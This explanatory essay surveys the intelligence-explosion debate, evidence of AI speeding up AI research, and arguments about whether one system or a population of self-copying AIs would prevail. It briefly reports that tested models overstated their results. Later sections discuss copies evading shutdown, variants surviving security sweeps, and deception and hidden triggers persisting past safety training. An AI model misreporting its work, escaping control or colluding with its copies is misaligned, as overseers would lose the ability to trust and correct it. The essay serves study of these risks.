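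AI has done much worse at inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

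Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, yet those researchers rejected both results.

These results come from a small sample of one training method and two research questions, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Still, the results fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. People seem to be making many of the judgements about which ideas to pursue and whether results are good, while AI does more and more of the work in between. A company can speed up a great deal this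 way, but it would still slow down if the people stopped working.

Tests of this kind are also becoming less informative. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that better models no longer score noticeably higher on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

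### Does the speed-up feed itself?

If a doubled rate of progress stayed doubled, the next five years would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate instead kept doubling every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old rate and so on, the same five years would bring 62 years' worth. METR's comparison of two periods can't show which of these Anthropic is heading for, because a single ratio doesn't show whether the faster rate is still rising.

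There is some indirect evidence of feedback. If ideas get harder to find, AI must help more each year just to keep progress at double its earlier rate, so a company that held that rate for several years would probably be benefiting from feedback. Anthropic has held it for about one year, and METR thinks other factors caused much of the initial speedup. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. This is perhaps its most important finding for the intelligence explosion, but it is among the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

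There is plenty of evidence that AI helps with AI research, and fairly good evidence from one company that it speeds up progress on tasks with clear answers. There is little evidence that the speed-up sustains itself. The assessment counts against anyone who saw no acceleration, but it is compatible with Naam's view that the feedback loop is still much too weak to cause runaway improvement.

### What researchers expect

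Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

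Seventeen researchers described roughly the same path. AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects. One professor expected that by then "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. Predictions diverged beyond that point. The researchers accepted that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Two academics disliked the term "intelligence explosion", but the other researchers were comfortable talking about one as if it would follow naturally from automated research.

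Willingness to discuss an explosion is different from expecting one soon, so the 23 of 25 should not be counted as supporters of FOOM. The 25 were also not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who consider the subject silly had little reason to accept. The researchers found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and asked early participants to recommend others.

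Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about access to models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only four expected a public release. Those who expected companies to keep them mainly argued that a release would help competitors and that the chips would be worth more doing research than serving customers. A startup founder disagreed, because the companies have to show investors growing revenue. If companies do keep these models to themselves, public models will become a worse guide to how far automation has gone, and outsiders will depend more on investigations like METR's.

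### What the companies say

The leading companies are openly trying to automate AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, according to Field and colleagues. Anthropic wrote in June that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI. It added that a system able to design its own successor without people does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

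Anthropic sounded more urgent by autumn. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and gave AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. In early November, Anthropic told investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra describes the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said they might already have passed an early warning threshold.

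Tom's Hardware reports that even after a threshold is crossed, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads.

### The forecasts

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes feedback that nobody has yet measured. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

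Forecasts that rely less on one trend are somewhat later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to Futu, an investors' news service. Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

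The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Clark and Erdil chose nearly the same deadline, but their percentages aren't directly comparable, because an AI could build its own successor and still be a worse surgeon or trial lawyer than the best humans.

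Recent surprises have mostly supported the forecasts with shorter timelines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

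## Would one system pull ahead, or would many advance together?

Premise 3 is that the explosion stays inside one system. If Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress, the premise depends on whether its rivals have done the same. Hanson expected growth to be shared, while Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest.

### Engelbart's tools and the human brain

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help improve one another. Its staff use each better version to build the next. UberTool sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, and it plans to expand suddenly once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

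The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better and better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, and it was using its own tools to make new ones. It still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much. Good tools also need "thousands of small insights", he wrote, and these usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

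He read economic history the same way. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but others could learn the new methods, so the pioneers' advantage was limited. *Tracing the steps*, a forum post about the live debate of 2011, describes his example of Edinburgh, which gained something from industrialising early but did not take over the world.

Yudkowsky's best example was the human brain, which gave one lineage of apes a lead that the others could not copy. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions, not counting farming or industry, on which a newcomer had taken over the world. His answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a new resource for that competitor or changes how it works. A computer mouse saves its inventor some time but doesn't change the inventor's brain, whereas an AI that discovers a better way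 to learn can use it to get better at making discoveries. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their past successes any more than human toolmaking teams do.

Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Its lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help it win again. The lead is smaller when competitors can copy one another, or when they buy from one another, because the winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several, but he and Hanson disagreed about how the factors applied to AI. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could matter a great deal, while Hanson expected capability to come from many smaller ones that firms trade and copy.

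The evolution of the human brain is a weak model for a race between AI companies. Chimpanzees couldn't copy the changes that made human brains more capable, whereas AI companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and buy similar chips. It is a better model for a project that no longer needs anything from outsiders and shares nothing with them, which is what UberTool was trying to become.

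### Services, populations and patchworks

Later writers questioned whether an intelligence explosion would take place in a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that AI research is a collection of tasks. One system could propose network designs, another could prepare data, and a third could test the results. As each task is automated, AI technology improves faster and faster, but no system has to rewrite itself or have any goal beyond finishing its task.

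Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services, a range of services wide enough to include developing new services. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe, since even a perfect translator needs no plan for acquiring power. In this picture, agents are among the products of AI development and don't drive it. Someone could still build a dangerous self-modifying agent, but people would probably already have superhuman services to use against it. Drexler also warned that these services could make such an agent easier to build and could help people who wanted to do harm.

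His account of how AI would improve AI has held up well, because developers do use many tools and training runs to improve it. His division of AI into bounded services has held up less well, because companies now sell general models that translate, write programs and pursue a goal over hundreds of steps. They do so partly because customers would rather hand over a whole job than combine twenty services to do it.

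In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI designing the next generation together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human pace. They call this an "intelligence recursion", and on paper it would match the work of a million researchers. Even if it sped up progress only tenfold, they think the first country to achieve it might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

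*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it. To write a financial report, for example, a coordinating agent might have a second agent search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run the analysis. None of them could produce the report alone. The economic case for such a "patchwork" is that using the best model for everything wastes money. Businesses seem to agree. A Mozilla executive cited in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

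A patchwork of AI systems could also become suddenly more capable without any single model improving. If someone released a much better coordinating agent, thousands of existing specialists might become far more capable as a group within days. Testing each model separately would miss this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, across a wide enough range of subjects, that none of their members can solve alone.

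Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most sweeping case against one system pulling ahead. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the picture of one mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, created new social units without upgrading individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and to resemble the growth of a city.

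They also report that reasoning models work partly by generating arguments between different points of view. Developers hadn't trained the models to do this, but it became more common when training rewarded only correct answers, and encouraging it made the models more accurate. This is evidence about how machines reason, but it doesn't support the prediction of a world with many powers, because one model from one company produces all the points of view.

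The historical argument doesn't rule out a takeover either. Human intelligence was social from the beginning, and human societies still pushed other apes aside. An explosion can involve a million cooperating agents and still have a single winner, as in the scenario of Hendrycks and colleagues, where all 10,000 copies belong to one project. Yudkowsky also allowed for this in 2008, when he noted that a successful competitor might divide into a "clade", a family of differing descendants. Hanson's position requires both that intelligence comes from groups and that those groups have different owners or different goals and remain roughly equal in power.

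### How far ahead are the leaders?

No developer has pulled far ahead yet. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks later and scored 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 two weeks after that. These differences are well within the margin of error. About two months after Opus 4.6 was released, Meta came within 0.2 points of its score.

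Even unusually large advances have come from two companies at about the same time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that they made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed.

Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its previous analysis. An open model only had to score close enough to count as caught up that the closed model's lead might be due to chance. Requiring a higher score raises the average lag to six months.

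How far open-weight models trail frontier models varies with the skill. In hacking, AISI's analysis put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

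These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which makes private tests, whose questions are secret, a useful comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The estimates also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, and if one company were starting to pull away, its lead would appear there first.

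Even important methods spread quickly. Reasoning models were the kind of breakthrough that might have given one project a lasting lead. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a rival, R1, the following January. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, China's Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Those were general benchmarks, so the release didn't refute his estimate, and Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is still at the lower end of his range.

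Moonshot's success also supports Hanson's view of where capability comes from. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes the model to good execution on things everyone already knew mattered, including data, algorithms and training environments. It says that copying American models by training on their answers can only have contributed a little.

Outspending rivals gives a company less of a lead than one might expect. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the open model that was only six to seven months behind in hacking. Spending could matter more if AI takes over the research. Today a company with ten times the chips still has to recruit from the same small pool of human experts as its rivals,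 but once AI does the research, it could run ten times as many researchers.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel claims more than this evidence supports. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he says that whoever leads, everyone else will have the same capability within months, and he uses this to argue for decentralised AI of the kind he is building. A handful of well-funded developers do catch up within months, but ordinary users wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the leading models from up to a year earlier.

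Up to late 2026, AI development has looked much more like Hanson's economy than Yudkowsky's brains. But people did most of the research in that period, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AI does it. The four-month gap could mean something very different then.

### How a lead of four months could grow

A lead measured in months can mean either how long ago the leader had the laggard's present ability or how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Published figures nearly always give the first. Neither measures how much more capable the leader is. In June 2026, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But the best closed model had already reached 60, according to *How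 far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. In one of his simpler cases, automating AI research makes progress ten times faster and changes nothing else. A rival four months behind the leader gets the same speedup four months later. The table counts progress from the moment the leader speeds up, in units of one month's progress at the old rate.

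| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The rival still reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, but the gap in capability has grown from four months of ordinary progress to 40. That is slightly more than the time between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. If the pace of progress only doubled, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the gap would grow to eight months of ordinary progress.

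For Hanson's leaks to stop the capability gap from growing, rivals would have to match each advance in about 12 days instead of four months. They might manage that for a clever change to a harness, but they would struggle with a new model that takes weeks or months to train, unless they stole its weights or the leader published them.

The leader could also narrow the gap by selling its best model. If rivals could use that model in their own research one month after the leader did, they would speed up in month one instead of month four, and the gap would settle at 13 instead of 40. Sales like this are a large part of why progress has been shared. If companies kept their best AI researchers to themselves, as some experts expect, they would be following the UberTool plan.

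A wide gap may not be permanent. If progress reaches a limit, the rival gets there four months after the leader and catches up. To stay ahead, the leader needs to do something during those months that the rival can't undo later. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Building factories or an army would take longer, and the leader might lose its advantage in thinking before they were ready.

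A state might also sabotage a rival that is about to pull ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they hope the threat alone will deter anyone from trying for sole control. If it does, several powers will stay roughly level because each fears the others, which is a much more dangerous way to share growth than the trade and copying Hanson had in mind. Deterrence also requires rivals to notice a lead in time, and in the example above the gap grows to more than five times its original size within two months.

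### Are thousands of copies one agent or many?

If one company pulls ahead with ten thousand copies of its best model doing the research, whether premise 3 is true depends on whether those copies count as one system. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses control as the criterion. It puts a tightly controlled society in the same category as a single individual, and contrasts both with a world of free agents that compete for computing power.

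Whether many AIs act as one system depends on whether they keep working towards the same outcome when their instructions, or their own survival, give them reason not to. Identical weights don't guarantee this. A tenant and a landlord could each hire a copy of the same model to negotiate the rent, and the copies would work against each other because their instructions differ. AIs with different weights might still act as one, since Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group such as a corporation can have aims that none of its members has, and can pursue them as a unit.

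Whether ten thousand copies of a model would behave like one agent depends partly on what they want. If training had accidentally given the model a desire for some particular state of the world, every copy would share that desire and gain from the others' success, so they would act as one. They might even cooperate without exchanging messages, since each could predict the others by asking what it would do in their place. If the same training mistake had instead given the model a desire to keep running, each copy might care only about itself and compete with the others for the same chips.

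Tomašev and colleagues note that AI agents can exchange information much faster than people, and that one coordinator could in principle deal with every member of a group without layers of managers. Copies of a single model would also be less likely to disagree about goals. Drexler doubts that AI systems would conspire, because he argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. Identical copies are the hardest case for his argument, because a developer who wants one system to report on another would do better with systems that don't share the same faults.

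Evans and colleagues propose to control AI through institutions, much as a courtroom relies on the roles of judge and lawyer regardless of who fills them. They also want the systems that check one another to have distinct values. If copies of one model filled every courtroom role, a flaw in its values could affect the judge as much as the lawyers. Developers could test for this by showing one copy evidence of another's misconduct and seeing whether it reports that copy as readily as it would a different company's model. A good result would be reassuring but not conclusive, since copies that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

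Whatever goals an AI's copies have, someone trying to switch them off has many systems to deal with. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that copies of an agent on other machines might keep running after their owner shuts down the original. A single decision can stop all the copies inside one company's data centre, but copies on machines that belong to different people would have to be found and stopped one at a time.

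## Why do some critics fear self-replicating systems more than a single mind?

Anyone who has to stop copies of an AI one at a time will catch the easy ones first. The copies that remain will be harder to find or to switch off, and if they can copy themselves, the next population will descend from them. Nobody has to plan this, and the copies don't need to be especially clever. Some critics of the single-mind argument think this process is the greater danger. Their reasoning runs as follows:

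1. Where things make copies of themselves, and the copies inherit differences that affect how well they spread, whatever spreads best becomes common.
2. AI systems are acquiring these properties.
3. Evading removal and gaining resources, such as computing power and money, help an AI system spread.
4. So these traits can become common without any person or AI intending them, and in systems well below human intelligence.

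Nothing in the list requires an intelligence explosion, a single winner or an AI with goals of its own. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, a 2022 commentary, goes further, arguing that computers can never be an existential threat unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. It doesn't count recursive self-improvement as replication. This claim is too strong, because a single machine that gained control of enough weapons could be an existential threat without replicating.

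### Selfishness without intent

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development is likely to meet all three.

People do most of the copying at first. Companies adapt models to different jobs, which supplies the variation. Developers build each version from earlier code, data and weights, so it resembles its predecessors. Customers keep some products and drop others, and rivals imitate the ones that sell. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's more successful Chrome.

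Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The two kinds behave alike nearly all the time, but the rival's agents do better when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, so more businesses buy them or copy the design. If the rival's kind leaves 1% more copies per generation, it grows from 1% of the population to half in about 460 generations. That takes about 115 years if a generation lasts three months, but less than three weeks if the programs copy themselves every hour. Hendrycks argues more generally that selection depends on the number of generations, not on years, and that AI generations could be very short.

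He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no plan, but it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the next host. Similarly, an office AI might outlast its competitors because the firm has tied it into the payroll and finds it awkward to remove. Under instrumental convergence, a planning system would choose to preserve itself, but the office AI could persist without making that choice.

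Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it includes an AI automating a task and leaving someone jobless. This definition would also cover a combine harvester. Showing that competition favours selfishness in this sense is much easier than showing that it favours AIs that resist their owners.

Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it would protect people. Vampire bats share blood with hungry companions, who may later return the favour. But exchanging favours would protect people only while they had something to offer, and far more capable AIs might need nothing from them. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives that share their genes. AIs would have far more in common with one another than with us, so this kind of loyalty would probably not extend to people.

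Hendrycks expects people to hand over decisions to AIs bit by bit, because businesses and armies that refuse will lose to those that don't. The main reason to fear a population of AIs more than a single mind is that building one AI with good goals wouldn't stop this, since other developers could build less scrupulous ones that outcompete it. Older accounts imagine a machine that takes over the world to achieve one fanatical goal, such as making paperclips, but Hendrycks thinks such an obsession would handicap an AI that had to compete with others.

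### Breeders and ecosystems

In Hendrycks's account, it makes little difference whether people or circumstances determine which AIs spread. The distinction is central to *Evolvable AI*, a paper by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, which the journal PNAS published in April 2026. In their breeder scenario, AI systems evolve but people choose which variants to copy. In their ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in the open, and whatever spreads best becomes common.

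Breeding is an ordinary engineering method. A developer can write fifty versions of an instruction, test them on the same problems, keep the best five, and make new variants of those. Programmers have used such "genetic algorithms" since the 1960s.

Tierra is a sealed computer simulation of an ecosystem, in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without a researcher choosing which survive. Parasites evolved that lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead, and then other parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. None of these programs had anything like intelligence, so Tierra shows that selection can produce cheating without any intent to cheat. But its designer made copying easy. A leading AI model would be harder to copy because it is far larger than a Tierra program and needs expensive hardware to run.

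Biology has other examples of simple things exploiting complicated ones. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the PNAS paper from Szathmáry's institute, cites rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* (2021) similarly argues that animal-level intelligence could be enough for evolving robots to do serious harm, because they have bodies and might cooperate as ants and wasps do. Müller and his co-authors therefore think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

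AI could also evolve much faster than animals do. A dog can't genetically pass on what it has learned, and its descendants have to wait for a useful mutation. An AI system could pass on its notes and skills, or design an improvement. It could also borrow code from unrelated systems, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria copying resistance genes from other lineages.

Müller and colleagues don't consider selective breeding of AI safe either. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but AI developers breed for problem-solving ability, which may include the ability to deceive people and get around controls.

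### What a sweep leaves behind

The PNAS paper warns that imperfect attempts to control an evolving system favour whatever escapes them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an unwanted AI system are running on other people's computers, and at first 1% of them are a variant that is harder to detect. Each sweep by security software removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the variant, and the survivors copy themselves back up to a million before the next sweep.

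| Sweep | Variant's share before | Copies that survive | Variant's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,900 | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 18,300 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 55,200 | 91% |

A copy of the variant is ten times as likely to survive a sweep as an ordinary copy, so the ratio of variants to ordinary copies rises tenfold with each sweep, from 1:99 to 10:99, then 100:99, then 1,000:99. The software doing the sweeps stays the same but becomes less effective. A fourth sweep would leave about 92,000 copies, more than eight times as many as the first.

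The general rule is an equation that Hendrycks cites because it contains nothing specific to biology. George Price, who devised it, related the change in a trait to its effect on survival and reproduction. If copying is exact, then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For the first sweep, z is 1 for the variant and 0 for the others, and w is the chance of survival. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.000891, and the average of w is 0.0109. Dividing the covariance by this average gives 0.082, so the variant's share rises by 8.2 percentage points, from 1% to 9.2%. If the trait made no difference to survival, the covariance would be zero and the share wouldn't change.

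The variant becomes common even if the population doesn't recover, but it is dangerous only if the population does. If nothing regrew between sweeps, three sweeps would leave about 11 of the million copies. The variant has to multiply tenfold between sweeps to keep up its numbers. If it multiplied only fivefold, its numbers would halve each time, and it would die out even while becoming nearly all of the remaining population.

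The HUN-REN summary says that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete", but it would be enough for controls to remove even the most resistant variant faster than it can copy itself. This could still be very difficult, because a large, long-lived population has more chances to produce a variant that is even harder to remove. People eradicated smallpox without a perfect vaccine, but as the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, it is the only infectious disease they have eradicated in humans.

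The example also assumes that a variant exists. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and selection could not favor one of a million identical copies over another if they ran on similar machines. In AI systems, differences between copies would have to come from further training, altered instructions, stored notes or rewritten code.

### Who chooses what gets copied?

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that, for now, people breed the machines. GPT-5 exists because a company decided what to build, keep and release, rather than because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left slightly different copies of itself.

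Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People have bred many kinds of dog for obedience, and they often kill dogs that attack someone. Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection just as wolves do, so we can't tell from those conditions whether AIs will be selfish. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, then predicts traits that are typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

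Boudry and Friederich add that processes can be more or less Darwinian. Engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, redesign a system in one large step, and borrow ideas from rival companies. The more they do this, the less a system's traits depend on a long line of slightly different ancestors. Borrowing makes AI evolution look very fast to Müller and colleagues, but Boudry and Friederich think it makes the process less like natural selection. Both views could be right, because a system that deliberately collected useful code would adapt quickly, but its choice of code would depend on what it was trying to do, which brings back the older worry about an AI's goals.

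Hendrycks had anticipated the objection about breeding, arguing that people under competitive pressure don't choose freely. If a company has to pick the most effective AI or go out of business, the market is in effect doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich answer that markets can also select for safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They argue that nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

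They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers understand so little of how it works. The comparison is weaker still because everybody notices when an airliner crashes, while an AI may hide its mistakes. An AI that hides them well might look safer than one that reports them, and customers who wanted safety would then choose the wrong one.

Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI to kill. They do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if the AIs "went feral", meaning they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive.

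However, they don't expect blind selection to govern a world of superintelligent machines, which would presumably plan their own evolution much more thoroughly than people have planned theirs. If this view is right, the single mind that MIRI feared would end the process that Hendrycks fears, though people might be no safer.

### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI* criticised the comparison with domestication as too reassuring. Boudry responded in essays and a short commentary in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their position in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), and Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?*. He takes evolution more seriously than many sceptics do. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

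Boudry disputes the claim that breeding for intelligence erodes control, pointing out that chess programs now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and operates computers is acquiring skills that would also help it evade controls. Boudry is right that skill alone gives a system no reason to evade them, but in an ecosystem, the variants that remained would be those that happened to do so, with or without a reason.

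Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights. Müller and colleagues say this is more like ecology than husbandry, because users may select for engaging models and criminals for models that can carry out attacks. Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that such variety makes it less likely that all AIs end up selfish. He adds that if a company breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's intentions, as with cigarettes.

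This is more useful for assigning blame than for predicting what will happen. A criminal who keeps whichever version gets past security software selects for evasion, just as the sweeps do. If that version later began to copy itself, it would already have a trait that blind selection might have taken many generations to produce.

Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that rewrites itself, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. An older theoretical design required a machine to prove mathematically that each change was an improvement. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the new system instead searches for changes that improve its performance in practice. Boudry objects that people chose the two sets of programming problems used to test it, and that scores on these tests largely determine which versions produce new ones. He is right that this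 is breeding, and it would become an ecosystem only if versions could get themselves copied in some way their designers hadn't chosen.

The PNAS paper says AI systems already deceive people, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive safety measures. Boudry thinks most of this is storytelling, in which a model given a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He adds that companies then train the behaviour away, so deception reduces a model's chances of having successors. Müller and colleagues answer that deception, whatever its origin, gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the deception works, but a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

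A lie can mislead a gatekeeper whether or not the liar benefits, and Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. But the evolutionary argument depends more on whether undetected deception accumulates. Companies can train away only the deception they notice, so their tests, like the sweeps, could leave subtler deception behind. It would accumulate only if later models inherited it. Boudry and Friederich say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect many generations of AI to become slightly more selfish each time without their designers noticing and responding.

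Müller and colleagues argue that breeders will be able to judge complex AI only by its behaviour and will therefore miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of catching the failure, but the system would fail about a thousand times over a billion tasks. Boudry accepts that this is a problem but replies that breeders have always worked this way, without knowing any genetics. That precedent doesn't make the problem smaller, and he and Friederich mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

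Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, escaping through accident or malice, and that people would struggle to eradicate them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Obedient AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and thinks feral AIs would threaten human survival only if one of them improved itself explosively.

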